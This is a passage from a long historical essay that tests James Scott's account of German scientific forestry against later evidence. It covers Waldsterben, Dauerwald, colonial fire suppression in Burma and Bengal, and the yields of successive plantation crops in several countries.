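Monoculture contributed to some extent. Conifer needles capture pollutants from fog and passing air very effectively, and spruce keeps its needles through the winter, when beech is bare. More acid therefore reaches the ground under spruce, and spruce litter also acidifies the topsoil. In the invented example above, the soil lasted 25 years with 5 units of acid arriving a year. If a beech canopy caught only 3 units a year, the same soil would last 50 years. Replacing beech with spruce in 1850 could have made a forest considerably more vulnerable to pollution in 1980.

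As with litter, though, the amount of acid a wood catches depends on which species grow there, not on how many. A pure beech wood would catch less acid than a mixture of spruce and fir, so the remedy would have been fewer conifers.

The pattern of damage is also hard to explain by monoculture. The damage that led to the alarm began in the 1970s with silver fir, which grows naturally in mixed mountain forests with beech and spruce. According to LON-CAPA, firs suffered more than spruces. From the late 1980s, crown surveys found broadleaved trees getting much worse, while spruce and pine stayed level or improved slightly. If conifer monoculture had been the main cause, spruce and pine should have declined most.

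Scott's argument therefore loses its most dramatic evidence. Without *Waldsterben*, he has no national catastrophe that Germans recognized as the result of monoculture and coined a word for. His claim about falling growth has to rest on Plochmann's figure and the Saxon studies, which support a decline in certain places. His arguments that pure stands are more exposed to storms and insects, and that villagers lost their pasture and firewood, don't depend on *Waldsterben*.

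In Scott's story, the forest fails because of what the foresters did to it, and they could have avoided this by leaving the old mixture alone. Near the Bohemian power stations, however, the old mixture would have included silver fir, which would probably have died before the spruce. So although the foresters left air pollution out of their tables, just as they left out soil life, this omission does not make Waldsterben an example of the failure Scott describes.

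## Did foresters notice the problem and correct it themselves?

Some foresters knew that smoke was a danger long before the alarm of 1981. Karl Gayer, a professor of forest science in Munich, listed smoke and sulphurous acid among the threats to pure conifer stands in *Der gemischte Wald*, his 1886 book in favour of mixed forest. He gave them half a sentence, after several pages on insects, fungi, snow and storms. By then, foresters had been discussing the spread of conifers for at least forty years.

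In 1844 Edmund von Berg, a chief forester in the Harz mountains, published a book on how spruce and pine were displacing the broadleaved woods of northern Germany. According to its title, he considered the change from the standpoint of forestry and the national economy, so he was writing about production and income more than beauty. He directed the forest academy at Tharandt from 1845 to 1866, including when Pressler began his campaign for shorter rotations.

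### Gayer's objection to betting on one species

Gayer wrote during a slump. Coal had replaced firewood and iron was replacing timber in ships and bridges, so beech forests had lost much of their value. Many foresters wanted to clear them for spruce or pine and cut the new trees at 70 or 80 years instead of 100 to 140. Gayer thought beech's loss of value should have made them more careful. Nobody had foreseen it fifty years earlier, and foresters still couldn't know what buyers would want when the new conifers were ready. Landowners across Europe had also been planting conifers for thirty or forty years, and all that timber might reach the market at the same time.

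This is mainly an argument about risk. Gayer admitted that a mixed forest could never earn as much as a pure one whose owner had guessed the market correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hectare of pure spruce will bring in 100 if spruce is in demand at felling time and 30 if it isn't, while a mixed stand will bring in 75 or 60. The spruce has the higher average only if the chance of strong demand is above about 55 percent. An owner who couldn't survive earning only 30 might prefer the mixture even if strong demand were more likely than that. Gayer's warning wasn't a very good forecast of prices at first. Two decades later, demand from the sawmills and pulp factories around Anthonsthal was still mainly for spruce.

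He had better evidence on physical damage. The forester Danckelmann had reported that pine stands in which beech and hornbeam made up only a fifth of the wood came through twenty years of insect outbreaks almost unharmed, while pure pine suffered badly. Bühler had measured about six times as much snow on the crowns of a closed spruce stand as on beech, and heavy snow snaps young trees. Storms in the late 1860s and early 1870s often blew down two or three times a forest's yearly cut, and in some places ten or twelve times. Bark beetles then attacked the surviving trees. In Saxony's state forests, the 1868 storm split so many trunks that only 50 percent of the wood was good enough to sell as timber, instead of the usual 80. None of these comparisons was an experiment, and some mixed stands may have stood on better or more sheltered ground.

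Gayer was more tentative about soil and yield. He thought spruce dried out the ground because its crowns and the moss beneath them kept off the rain, but he acknowledged that nobody had studied the question thoroughly. He also cited a forester named Haas, who had compared the growth of 80-year-old stands on the same kind of ground. A mixture of pine, spruce and fir had grown 18 percent faster than pure spruce and 28 percent faster than pure pine. All three are conifers, though, so the result did not help foresters decide whether to keep the beech.

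Gayer estimated that at most 18 to 20 percent of German forest was properly mixed, compared with over 70 percent in France. According to official figures from 1884, conifer stands covered 65.5 percent of Germany's forest area. Gayer blamed grazing and litter raking for starting the change. Raking helped conifers spread because their seedlings can't establish themselves under a thick layer of leaves. But he blamed foresters most, for hurrying to replace one crop with the next. Felling large adjoining areas saved money on harvesting, transport and supervision, but left bare ground where they could plant little except spruce and pine.

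Foresters also had a taste for order. Gayer knew of forests where, until shortly before he wrote, they had cut every broadleaved tree out of the conifers and every conifer out of the broadleaves. This supports Scott's claim that officials wanted the forest to look like their tables. In Gayer's account, however, most of the damage came from clear-felling, which was cheap and fast and would have favoured spruce even if nobody had cared about straight rows. His remedy was to let the forest regenerate slowly, in clumps and groups of different species.

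### Möller's forest without a final harvest

A few foresters soon began changing their own woods. Friedrich August Christian Erdmann worked at Erdmannshausen, in Lower Saxony, from 1892 to 1924. *130 Jahre „Waldbau auf natürlicher Grundlage“ in Erdmannshausen* (Böckmann, Höher and colleagues, 2022) describes his method, which included treating soil he regarded as diseased.

Alfred Möller, who became much better known, had studied fungi in Brazil before he took charge of the Prussian forest academy at Eberswalde. In *Der Dauerwaldgedanke* (1922), he argued that foresters had gone wrong by thinking like farmers. A wheat field has a natural harvest date because wheat dies soon after it ripens. Foresters set a harvest date for every stand too, although forests have no natural one. They cleared the stand at the end of this rotation and called any wood taken earlier an "intermediate" yield.

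He also objected to treating the soil as a fixed base for the trees. Trees alter the soil they feed on, so he regarded the two as a single organism that clear-felling destroys. This view contradicts the standard form of Faustmann's formula, in which every new crop starts on equally good ground.

Möller called his alternative Dauerwald, or "continuous forest". Foresters remove single trees every year or every few years. They start with unstable, damaged or poorly growing trees, and later also fell healthy ones as each reaches a target thickness. Seedlings come up in the gaps, and foresters can plant other species among them. Möller insisted on a mixture of species and ages, but he didn't want to leave the forest to nature and didn't rule out planting.

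The foresters decide how much wood to take based on the condition of the trees, so they can't look up the amount in a yield table beforehand. They can't rely on a rotation or the normal forest either, so they have to keep measuring the stock to check whether they are cutting too much. Möller admitted that this took more skill than clear-felling and that owners could abuse it. For example, an owner could remove all the most valuable trees and call it selective felling.

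He mainly promised more wood. In a 2021 reprint of the book, the argument that Dauerwald produces a larger volume than clear-felled forest takes up about fifteen pages, and the chapter on beauty about two. He called Dauerwald the only truly rational way to run a forest. He accepted the goal of the foresters he attacked, but argued that their method was a poor way to reach it.

A spruce wood near Munich shows how such a change can work. Martin Schmitt described it in 1994 in *Der Dauerwald*, the magazine of ANW, the German association for near-natural forestry. Foresters had planted the stand after a clear-felling, and it was almost 80 years old when the city bought it in 1955 to protect its water supply. The city's foresters planted silver fir in the existing gaps and added beech from 1958. In 1962 they started felling single trees. They returned about every four years and took an average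 of 30 m³ per hectare each time.

By 1991 young trees up to 16 metres tall were growing under the whole stand, while the old trees still held 430 to 450 m³ of wood per hectare. The spruces were nearly all the same age, but their trunks ranged from 8 to more than 80 cm across. The city had replaced a uniform stand without clearing it, although this took well over thirty years. It had also permanently fenced the site to keep people out. The fence probably kept out deer too, so an unfenced wood might not have done as well.

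### What Bärenthoren could prove

Möller's main example was Bärenthoren, a poor pine estate south-west of Berlin that its owner, Friedrich von Kalitsch, had managed by selective felling since 1884. Möller came across it by chance in 1911 (Engel 2026, *Dauerwald*) and then used its records from 1884 to 1913 to argue that careful felling could restore exhausted ground and make it produce more timber.

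Even if growth on the estate rose a great deal, thirty years of one owner's records can't establish that selective felling was the cause. Young stands grow faster as they age under any kind of management. In the earlier spruce example, a stand adds an average of 7 m³ a year up to the age of 40, and 11 m³ a year over the next twenty years. An estate with mostly young trees in 1884 would therefore have had a large increase in growth by 1913 without any change of method. Poor soil can also recover when people stop raking litter, whether or not the forester clear-fells.

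For comparison, the timber stock in Saxony's state forests had grown by nearly a quarter in the thirty years to about 1879, under the regulated felling by area that Möller wanted to abolish. A convincing test of Bärenthoren would have required comparing it with similar stands nearby, of the same ages and on the same soil, that another owner was clear-felling.

In 1925, the same year his study of Saxony's failing spruce came out, Wiedemann wrote about Möller's ideas and called the excitement a "Dauerwald storm". Alfred Dengler, who took over Möller's chair at Eberswalde, was a declared opponent, according to Wikipedia's *Alfred Möller (Forstwissenschaftler)*. Dengler also complained that people used the word Dauerwald for too many different things. Möller was partly responsible, because he said Dauerwald was a guiding principle that would produce completely different forests in different places.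 That makes it very hard to say what result would count against it.

Möller had promised that Dauerwald would produce more timber than clear-felling, but its advocates have since put less weight on that claim. Hans von der Goltz, who chaired the near-natural forestry association, wrote in a preface to the 2021 reprint that anyone who pursues the maximum yield risks losing the forest. He recommended Dauerwald because it serves many purposes reasonably well without maximizing any of them, and he thought the extra work paid for itself. Advocates now argue for it mainly on the grounds of stability, soil and water, which is closer to Gayer's argument about risk.

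### A scientist who wanted more timber and fewer monocultures

Henrik Hesselman, a leading researcher at Sweden's state institute for experimental forestry and later its director, visited Bärenthoren with Möller in 1921. He helped set up the national forest inventory and wanted Swedish forests to supply industry with as much wood as they could. But the "rational" forestry he called for meant choosing trees to suit the soil on each site. As early as 1905, he proposed mixtures of up to ten broadleaved species for Sweden's wooded meadows so that the country could import less oak and ash.

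After his 1921 tour he mocked plantations whose trees stood like soldiers in rows, and said they were unprofitable as well as lifeless. He called the pure conifer plantations on former beech land in southern Sweden "abominations". He objected to pure conifer stands because of their effect on the humus. In a mixed stand, fallen beech leaves help microbes turn nitrogen into a form trees can use.

Hesselman did not accept all of Möller's programme. In Sweden's cold north he recommended clear-felling, because he believed the soil needed direct sun before bacteria would release its nitrogen. He opposed both monoculture in the south and a general ban on clear-felling because he judged forestry methods by their effect on the particular soil.

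Hesselman saw more research as a reason to make the forest more varied, and he had colleagues who agreed. His mentor, Gunnar Andersson, who also wanted Sweden to get more timber out of its land, had dismissed the old Prussian plantations in 1903. Scott's account, by contrast, makes it easy to see science as what simplified the forest.

### Three years as national policy

Dauerwald first had a chance to become national policy under the Nazis. Walter von Keudell had managed his estate at Hohenlübbichow, now in Poland, by similar methods since 1902. In 1934 the regime put him in charge of the German forest service, and he tried to introduce Dauerwald across the country. He resigned in 1937, while Germany was preparing for war. Three years is less than 4 percent of an 80-year rotation, so the experiment provides almost no evidence of whether the method works on a national scale.

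Dauerwald predates the Nazi regime. Möller died in 1922, and Kalitsch had begun at Bärenthoren half a century before Keudell's appointment. Some people associate Dauerwald with Nazi ideas because the regime talked of an "eternal forest", which was also the title of a 1936 propaganda film.

After the war, East Germany practised forestry based on tending the standing stock until the end of the 1950s. The state later switched to what it called industrial production methods. In West Germany, supporters founded the near-natural forestry association in 1950, but for decades its ideas spread mainly through individual estates and forest offices. The first large state programme that Engel mentions is Lower Saxony's from 1990, which set long-term ecological goals for the state forests. The word Dauerwald doesn't appear in any of its thirteen points. Other states followed.

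Converting the pure stands was bound to be slow. On rotations of 80 to 120 years, foresters fell roughly 1 percent of a forest with an even spread of ages each year. If they had replaced every felled stand with a mixture from 1990 onwards, they would have converted 23 to 35 percent of the area by 2018. Foresters can start earlier by planting under living trees, as in Munich, but those stands also remained mostly spruce for decades.

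Engel cites a 2022 estimate that 22 to 30 percent of Europe's forests are under some form of continuous cover. Pommerening, Widman and Szmyt found in *The origin and beginnings of modern Continuous Cover Forestry in Europe* that foresters have more than fifty names for its variants. The 2022 estimate can't be compared with Gayer's 18 to 20 percent, because Gayer was counting mixed stands and a forest under continuous cover can consist mostly of one species.

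Brandenburg's experience suggests that some forests are much easier to change than others. Its 2004 guidelines recommend Dauerwald-like management for beech, and Engel observes that officials mostly use the term "Dauerwald" for beech and other trees that tolerate shade. Möller had developed the idea for pine, which needs more light and so has trouble growing in small gaps.

### Why it took so long

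The simplest explanation is money. In Gayer's day, only oak and conifer trunks reliably made money for an owner, and oak grows slowly. An owner who counted interest had even less reason to change, since land under declining spruce could be worth slightly more than land under a stable mixture. Some experts also pushed against change. In 1908 Count Törring-Jettenbach, advised by the forestry professor Max Endres, asked Bavaria's upper house to reduce the large stock of old timber in the state forests, much of it spruce. Both men saw the old trees as idle capital, but most were still standing when a forester might have wanted to plant beech and fir beneath them.

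Losses from pure stands were also hard to see in the accounts. Gayer complained that Germany kept no statistics on yearly damage or on the cost of preventing it, and he thought this helped supporters of pure conifer stands dismiss the danger. Strong demand for timber also hid some of the damage, and Gayer thought the storm losses would have been far worse if they had come in the slump after 1875.

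The length of a rotation made it even harder to learn from mistakes. Gayer thought a fair comparison of the income from two methods would have to last at least as long as the trees took to grow. No forester could finish such a comparison, and Gayer said new managers rarely continued what their predecessors had started.

Deer can undo a conversion even where the owner is willing to pay for it. They prefer eating young fir and broadleaved trees to eating spruce, so a forester can plant a mixture and end up with mostly spruce. Fencing protects the young trees but is expensive. Reducing the number of deer would also help, but many owners and tenants value the hunting. Von der Goltz argued that keeping large numbers of deer for hunters prevents mixed Dauerwald on most of Germany's forest area.

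Habit and organization account for much of the remaining delay. Engel lists a shortage of trained foresters and forest workers, sawmills that depend on large quantities of standard timber, subsidies, and unsuitable methods of inventory and planning. Selective felling requires someone who can judge individual trees, whereas a crew can clear-fell and replant from written instructions. Möller also wanted managers whose other duties wouldn't take them away from the forest. An administration that had saved money by employing fewer such people would have had to hire more.

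Foresters also had a legitimate scientific reason to hesitate. In 1994, more than seventy years after Möller had promised higher yields, Schmitt wrote that hardly any reliable growth figures existed for Dauerwald-like stands outside the traditional mountain forests of spruce, fir and beech.

The critics' careers don't fit very well with the argument, which a defender of Scott could make, that the forest institutions simply ignored them. Von Berg and Möller directed academies, Gayer held a chair in Munich, and Keudell ran the national forest service. When Möller spoke to the German Forestry Association at Dessau in 1922, his audience gave him an extraordinary reception.

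Forestry institutions took the advice that was easiest to use. Swedish authorities soon adopted Hesselman's case for clear-felling in the north but did little with his case for mixing species. After 1945 they had machines that worked best on large clearings and fertilizer that could partly replace beech leaves in enriching the soil. In Germany, too, administrations kept asking for proof that mixed forests would pay. Their predecessors had planted pure spruce on a huge scale without requiring such proof, before anyone could have measured a second crop.

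## What happened when the German model went abroad?

Using German methods abroad tested them sooner than waiting for a second crop of spruce, because the trees, the climate and the governments were all different. Burma had natural forests of teak, a hardwood that shipbuilders prized. Britain had hardly any forest left, and the American West had old forests that loggers had barely touched.

### Counting teak in Burma

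The British turned to scientific forestry in Burma after unrestricted logging by timber traders had depleted the teak of Tenasserim, in the south, within about thirty years of the British conquest (Bryant 1993, *Contesting the Resource*). After Britain annexed neighbouring Pegu in 1852, the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, insisted that its teak belonged to the state. In 1856 Dietrich Brandis, a German botanist, took charge of the forests. He got the post through a relative by marriage, a British general (McManus 1999, *Histories of Forestry*). A boat carrying his botanical library then sank in the Rangoon River, which encouraged him to concentrate on forestry.

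Brandis's survey resembled Beckmann's in Saxony. He had the teak counted along roads, ridges and streams and sorted by girth. The counters recorded each tree by bending down a notch on a strip of bamboo, since rain and dew made notebooks hard to use. Brandis combined the counts with estimates of how fast teak grows. For example, if a forest held 24,000 trees big enough to fell, and the next size down needed 24 years to reach that size, foresters could take about 1,000 trees a year. The calculation works only if enough smaller trees are growing to replace those felled, and a shortage of seedlings would not affect the cut for decades.

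Under these plans, foresters in Burma kept a mixed forest rather than replacing it with rows of teak, though they treated most of its species as weeds. Only about one tree in ten in a "teak forest" was teak, and clearing the rest to replant would have cost too much. Under a plan of 1885, which became the model for others, foresters divided a reserve into blocks, felled the mature teak in each block in turn, and removed climbers and competing trees.

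### Shutting villagers out

The Indian Forest Act of 1878 gave officials two main ways to control a forest. In a "reserved" forest, villagers kept only the rights that an official had recorded when the government created the reserve. In a "protected" forest, they could generally continue any use until the government prohibited it. Burma got a similar law in 1881. The 1878 Act also provided for village forests, which Brandis had recommended on the model of those in Germany and France. Colonial officials thought these would interfere with timber supply and profit, and rarely created any.

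Bryant finds that the rights recorded in Burma's forest reserves typically left villagers too little land for grazing, farming and cutting wood. Anyone with rights in a reserve also had to help fight fires there. Many came late or stayed away, and some lit fires themselves. In 1891, after a series of suspicious fires, a forester in Tharrawaddy offered 100 rupees for information, but nobody came forward.

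The Karen grew crops in temporary clearings in the hills. Under a system called taungya, they planted teak among their crops for the foresters, tended it for a few years and moved on. This gave the forest department cheap plantations, which covered about 70,000 acres by 1906. But the teak then occupied the ground for 150 years or more. By the 1890s, according to one official report, the Karen in West Salween were beginning to see that they were "virtually building themselves out".

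### Keeping fire out of teak and sal

Colonial foresters were especially proud of keeping fire out of the forests. An army officer named Michael had tried this in the teak woods of southern India before Brandis reached Burma, so it was not simply a German import, but Brandis became one of its leading advocates. In 1876 his colleague Baden-Powell, who helped design Indian forest policy, compared defenders of forest fires to people who questioned whether the earth was round.

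In Burma the area under fire protection grew from 150 square miles in 1880–81 to 8,268 in 1904–05, about two-fifths of the reserves. Less than 8 percent of the protected area burned in 1904–05. The department usually judged fire protection by the share of the area that did not burn, and by that measure the policy was working well.

Sivaramakrishnan (1996), in *The Politics of Fire and Forest Regeneration in Colonial Bengal*, explains how fire suppression went wrong for sal, another hardwood that the railways used for sleepers. People burned the moist grassland of northern Bengal almost every year. The fires killed the shoots of young sal, but the roots survived and thickened. When foresters stopped the burning, these plants grew quickly and formed good young stands. But evergreen shrubs and creepers also spread. They shaded the ground and kept it damp, so new sal seedlings could not establish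 themselves.

Trafford, a forest officer in Jalpaiguri, estimated the number of sal saplings on 244 acres ten years apart:

| Diameter | 1894–95 | 1904–05 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 inches | not recorded | very scarce | |
| 3–6 inches | 2,212 | 1,200 | −46% |
| 6–9 inches | 2,636 | 1,663 | −37% |
| 9–12 inches | 2,832 | 2,523 | −11% |

Some saplings would have grown out of the smaller size classes, but younger ones should have replaced them, and there were very few. Young sal was plentiful in the privately owned forests of neighbouring Goalpara, where people burned and grazed the land every year.

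Fire protection therefore produced a fine crop of sal at first, but later left too few trees to replace it. The foresters had credited their policy with a crop that depended on the burning they had stopped. This fits the pattern of Scott's parable better than most of the German evidence does, although nobody had planted a monoculture.

Teak suffered in a similar way. In 1896 Herbert Slade, a Burma forester who had trained at the French forestry school in Nancy, argued that yearly ground fires helped teak. One senior colleague complained that this would take Indian forestry back to its beginnings. A few years later R. S. Troup compared plots in Tharrawaddy and found ten times as many teak seedlings where fires had continued. In 1907 Burma's chief conservator warned that felling teak while keeping fire out was killing it off in most of the country's forests.

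Assam gave up fire protection by 1915, and after the First World War Burma kept it only for young plantations. In Bengal, fire returned as part of taungya, because some forests had become too damp to burn unless foresters felled them first. Burma's policy changed about twenty years after Slade's article, which was slow but much faster than the conversion of German spruce. Foresters could count missing seedlings within a decade, without waiting for a whole crop to mature.

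They could have noticed sooner. Brandis observed in 1879 that burnt sal had unusually strong roots. Sivaramakrishnan also mentions forest guards who doubted the policy early on and secretly burned the forests they were supposed to protect, if only to make bigger fires less likely.

The damage to teak may have lasted. In 1994 the Burmese researcher Keh reported that natural teak forests had fewer trees in the younger age groups than in the older ones, the reverse of what a sustained supply requires. He listed fire protection as one possible cause, along with high rainfall and delayed felling.

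### Planting Britain's bare hills

German forestry reached Britain largely through India. William Schlich was a German who had succeeded Brandis as head of the Indian forest service. He began training officers for India at an engineering college in Surrey in 1885 and moved to Oxford in 1905. British universities used his five-volume *Manual of Forestry* until the late 1930s. Other men who had returned from India taught forestry in Edinburgh.

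During the First World War, Britain lost access to much of its imported timber and felled its own woods until they covered less than 5 percent of the land. The government set up the Forestry Commission in 1919 to build a timber reserve for the next war. The commission mostly planted bare uplands with even-aged conifers, especially Sitka spruce from the Pacific coast of North America. In the 1930s many of its foresters favoured more natural methods, but even-aged conifers were the easiest to establish and manage on open hillsides.

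The plantations outlasted the original reason for planting them. In 1957 a government review concluded that a nuclear war would be too short for a timber reserve to matter. Foresters then had to show a commercial return, and they turned to shorter rotations, fertilizer and fast-growing monocultures to supply pulp and board mills.

The British case tests only part of Scott's story. The new forests replaced moor and rough grazing, so the first crop had no rich woodland soil to use up. The spruce generally grew well, and most complaints were about other things, such as dark rectangular blocks of trees on the hills, drains across the moors and restricted access for walkers and local people.

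### Old forest in the American West

Bernhard Fernow, who had trained as a forester in Prussia, took charge of the US government's small Division of Forestry in 1886. In 1898 he left to run a new forestry college at Cornell University, where he began clear-felling hardwoods in the Adirondack mountains and replanting with conifers. Wealthy neighbours objected, and in 1903 the governor of New York cut off the college's funding. Gifford Pinchot, an American who had studied at Nancy after seeking Brandis's advice, succeeded Fernow in Washington. In 1905 he became the first head of the US Forest Service, which managed the national forests.

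Both men wanted sustained yield, but the idea had very different consequences in an old forest. In a German wood that earlier owners had overcut, the foresters' formulas gave a smaller cut until the stock recovered. In old growth the stock is far above normal, and net growth is close to zero because dying trees lose about as much wood as the others add. McManus describes how foresters who took the normal forest as their standard came to call such forests "unproductive" and "decadent".

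The 8,000-hectare example used earlier shows how much this matters. It had a normal stock of 2.8 million m³ and a normal cut of 70,000 m³ a year. Suppose instead that it is old growth with 800 m³ per hectare, or 6.4 million m³ in all. Hundeshagen's rule then gives

yearly cut = 70,000 × (6.4 / 2.8) = 160,000 m³

The annual cut falls as the old trees disappear, eventually settling at 70,000 m³. A town that built its sawmills for the early years would lose more than half of its logs. In 1922 the American forester Edward Hanzlik proposed a rule for such forests that spread the cutting of the old timber over a whole rotation. On an 80-year rotation, the cut would start at 80,000 m³ a year. This would avoid the large drop in logs for the sawmills, but the original old growth would still be gone after eighty years.

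Large parts of the Blue Mountains, in eastern Oregon and Washington, once had open forests of huge ponderosa pines. Langston, in *Forest Dreams, Forest Nightmares* (1995), argues that the foresters who arrived in the early twentieth century had good intentions. They saw old pines that were hardly growing, and encouraged companies to log them quickly because they wanted vigorous young pines in their place, so that the forest would yield timber indefinitely.

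They also put out fires, which they blamed for killing the seedlings they needed. Frequent light fires had kept these forests open, because thick-barked pines survived them and young firs did not. Sheep and cattle ate the grass that had carried the flames. With the big pines felled and the fires suppressed, firs filled the gaps. The crowded firs were vulnerable to drought and needle-eating insects, and they let fires climb into the crowns of the remaining pines.

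Ponderosa pine still grows in the Blue Mountains, so the blog review *Nancy Langston, Forest Dreams, Forest Nightmares* (2008) goes too far in describing the outcome as the loss of the ponderosa forests that the foresters had expected to strengthen. But in *A tragic tale* (2011), a review of Langston's book in the Baker City Herald, a local journalist judged that the area's three national forests were still in much the same poor state as when Langston wrote. The cover of a Forest Service paper, *Active Management of Blue Mountains Dry Forests* (Powell, 2011), shows an "excellent stand" of ponderosa pine in a photograph from a 1917 publication.

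The normal forest was only partly responsible. Lumber companies wanted the big pines and felled them on private land without any theory of sustained yield. The theory mattered on public land, where foresters could have refused to allow the felling, because it justified fast logging as a step towards a permanent supply. It had less to do with putting out fires. Hundeshagen's formula doesn't require foresters to put out ground fires, although an owner who expects every hectare to be full of young trees will be reluctant to let any burn.

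### How German was it?

Scott describes German forestry as the dominant science of its day, which other countries took as their standard. Foresters' training supports this, since foresters across the British and Dutch empires learned German principles. The German foresters Brandis and Schlich also ran India's forests. In *Empires of Forestry*, Vandergeest and Peluso (2006) argue that the practice was much more mixed. They found that local ecology, economics and politics produced hybrid forms of forestry in Java, Borneo, Malaya and Siam (now Thailand).

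In Malaya, for example, foresters poisoned or thinned unwanted trees so that valuable species would regenerate naturally. They explained the method with American theories about how one plant community replaces another. J. N. Oliphant, who worked there, ridiculed artificial regeneration as "planting measles" and thought even trained foresters could never fully understand a rainforest. He was an insider who later directed the Imperial Forestry Institute at Oxford for eight years.

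These findings correct Scott's account of the methods more than his account of the aim. The Malayan foresters kept a mixed forest, but they still poisoned trees because nobody would buy them. Vandergeest and Peluso also find that forestry became more uniform after 1945, when the UN's FAO promoted standard categories, training and statistics. By then the model had colonial and American elements as well as German ones.

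In 1896 Siam's government set up a forest department by hiring British foresters from Burma to introduce the system used there. But the Interior Ministry opposed limits on local people's use of the forests, and the foresters could not impose the controls they had known in Burma. Siam was never a colony, and its ministers had reasons to keep villagers on their side. The exclusion of villagers from forests in India and Burma therefore depended on political power and did not follow automatically from measuring trees or planning a yield.

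After the foresters changed their minds about fire, they brought back burning, which villagers had practised all along, but villagers did not regain control of the forest. The foresters set up forest villages to supply labour for planting. The plan for one division of Burma limited each villager to six acres of farmland, partly because anyone with more might become "too affluent".

Sal and teak failed to regenerate mainly because the German model did not suit the local ecology. Keeping fire out did the most harm in moist forests where the valuable trees depended on burning. In the drier forests of south-west Bengal, where villagers often burned the forest despite the policy, sal generally regenerated well. Even a forester who valued only timber would have wanted those fires if he had understood their effects.

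The simplified model most clearly misled foresters about old growth. The yield formulas treated an old pine as wood that no longer earned a return, so better measurements of its growth would only have strengthened the case for felling it. The model also made the regeneration failure harder to see, because a plan based on trees big enough to sell could look sound for decades after the seedlings had disappeared.

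## Why do many single-species plantations keep producing?

In warmer countries, foresters fell plantation trees after a few decades, and some eucalyptus after about seven years, so one research programme can measure three crops in a row on the same ground. This is hardly possible with German spruce. Many of these plantations are at least as uniform as the ones Scott describes, so they are a good test of whether a single species wears out its soil.

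### Three crops of pine in Swaziland

The best records come from the Usutu forest in Swaziland, now Eswatini, where the company Sappi grew the pine *Pinus patula* for pulp on about 62,000 hectares. Evans began measuring plots there in 1968, after hearing that second crops of pine were failing in South Australia. Sappi clear-felled large blocks every 15 to 17 years and replanted through the branches and tops that loggers left behind. It did not thin the trees, and the research plots received no fertilizer.

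Evans, in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, compares the second and third crops at 13 or 14 years of age:

| Soil | Plots | Crop | Trees per hectare | Mean height (m) | Volume (m³ per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite and gneiss | 38 | Second | 1,386 | 17.5 | 294 |
| Granite and gneiss | 38 | Third | 1,248 | 18.7 | 326 |
| Gabbro | 11 | Second | 1,213 | 16.7 | 244 |
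| Gabbro | 11 | Third | 1,097 | 16.8 | 255 |

On granite and gneiss, which underlie most of the forest, the third crop held 11 percent more wood in 10 percent fewer trees. The gain in height was statistically significant, but the gain in volume narrowly missed significance. In an earlier analysis of 24 plots, Evans found a 6.4 percent gain in volume. It is therefore safer to conclude that yields didn't fall than that they rose by any particular amount.

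About 13 percent of the forest grows on gabbro soils, which are poor in phosphate. The second crop there held roughly 18 percent less wood than the first, although the first-crop figures are less reliable because Evans had to reconstruct them from tree stems and neighbouring plots. Yields didn't fall any further in the third crop. Phosphorus and potassium fertilizer corrected the decline on Sappi's ordinary stands, according to *The significance of residual phosphorus and potassium fertiliser in countering yield decline*. Sappi grew the same species in the same way on both kinds of soil, so monoculture alone can't explain why yields declined on only one.

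Better seed might have hidden a small decline from other causes. Evans first reported no genetic improvement between the crops, but later accepted that some of the third-crop trees probably came from better stock. On the other hand, the third crop grew through a severe drought.

### How South Australia reversed its decline

The South Australian failure was worse than the one Plochmann described. FAO's *Productivity changes and sustainability of radiata pine plantation forests* reports that, in inventories from the 1950s, second crops of radiata pine produced 25 to 65 percent less than the first on about 85 percent of the state's plantation area. Evans puts the average drop at 30 percent.

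Most of these plantations were on poor, sandy soil. After felling the first crop, crews burned the slash and ploughed the ground. Researchers found that an intense fire could remove 570 to 930 kg of nitrogen per hectare, while rain brought back only 1.5 to 2 kg a year. At that rate, rain alone would take roughly 300 to 600 years to replace the loss. Grass and other weeds then spread among the seedlings and competed with them.

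The first attempts at a cure failed. In the early 1970s foresters tried combining intensive weed control and nitrogen-rich fertilizer, and the combination worked so well that the state required it for all replanting from 1976. When they began planting the third crop in the 1980s, they also stopped burning and used better-bred seedlings. FAO reports that this crop is growing 60 to 230 percent faster than the second and 4 to 30 percent faster than the first. *Assessment of Code of Practice for Plantation Forestry* (Raison, Smethurst and colleagues, 2012) also describes many third crops in the region as substantially more productive than earlier ones.

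Part of this history fits Scott's explanation. The first pines grew on land cleared of eucalypt woodland and had nitrogen and organic matter that the second crop lacked. But fire had destroyed much of that supply, and yields recovered without a change of species. If the foresters had blamed monoculture and planted a mixture while still burning the slash, the mixture would probably have grown badly too.

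Radiata pine doesn't always respond so well. In Chile, researchers applied the same planting treatments to two successive crops on volcanic sand. *Effect of Maintained Early Silvicultural Treatments over Two Rotations and Climate Change* reports that survival to age three fell from 90.5 percent in the first crop to 62.2 percent in the second, and volume fell from 6.58 to 1.16 m³ per hectare. Two years of weed control raised the second crop's survival to 85.8 percent, but its volume to only 2.02 m³. The second crop got a third less rain while becoming established, so drought may explain much of the decline. Growth at age three also doesn't reliably predict the final harvest.

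### Eucalyptus in Brazil and Sitka spruce in Britain

Brazil has 7.8 million hectares of eucalyptus, and its planted forests produce an average of 35.7 m³ per hectare a year, according to industry figures in Tridge's *Brazil sets record in planted forests* (2025). McMahon and Jackson (2019) used 33 years of satellite images to detect when growers had felled and replanted thousands of stands in the south-east. They estimated the wood in each crop from the way its foliage reflected light, and concluded that more intensive management had maintained wood production over multiple harvests.

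*Because people had put them there*, a forest economist's December 2025 post from Ohio State University, cites an estimate that Brazilian plantation yields rose by more than 2 percent a year for 25 years, or at least 64 percent in total. Much of the increase came from changing the trees. Growers at the Brazilian company Aracruz keep replacing their clones with faster-growing ones, and FAO warns that this could hide damage to the soil.

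Coppicing avoids this problem because the new shoots have the same genes as the felled trees. *Contrasting Weather and Stocking Effects on Eucalyptus Initial Coppice Response in Brazil* notes that coppice crops often yield less than the first crop. But Evans attributes most of this decline to dead stumps and ageing roots, so it isn't good evidence of worn-out soil either.

In Britain, most second crops have grown at least as well as the first. Foresters had to apply phosphate to establish the first Sitka spruce on the uplands, but Evans reports that they haven't needed to reapply it when replanting. The highest average growth rate that Sitka stands reach has also risen, by about 1 m³ per hectare per year for each later decade of planting. That trend comes from comparing stands of different ages, mostly on different ground, so better planting methods, breeding and nitrogen from polluted air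 could all have contributed.

### Chinese fir, teak and acacia

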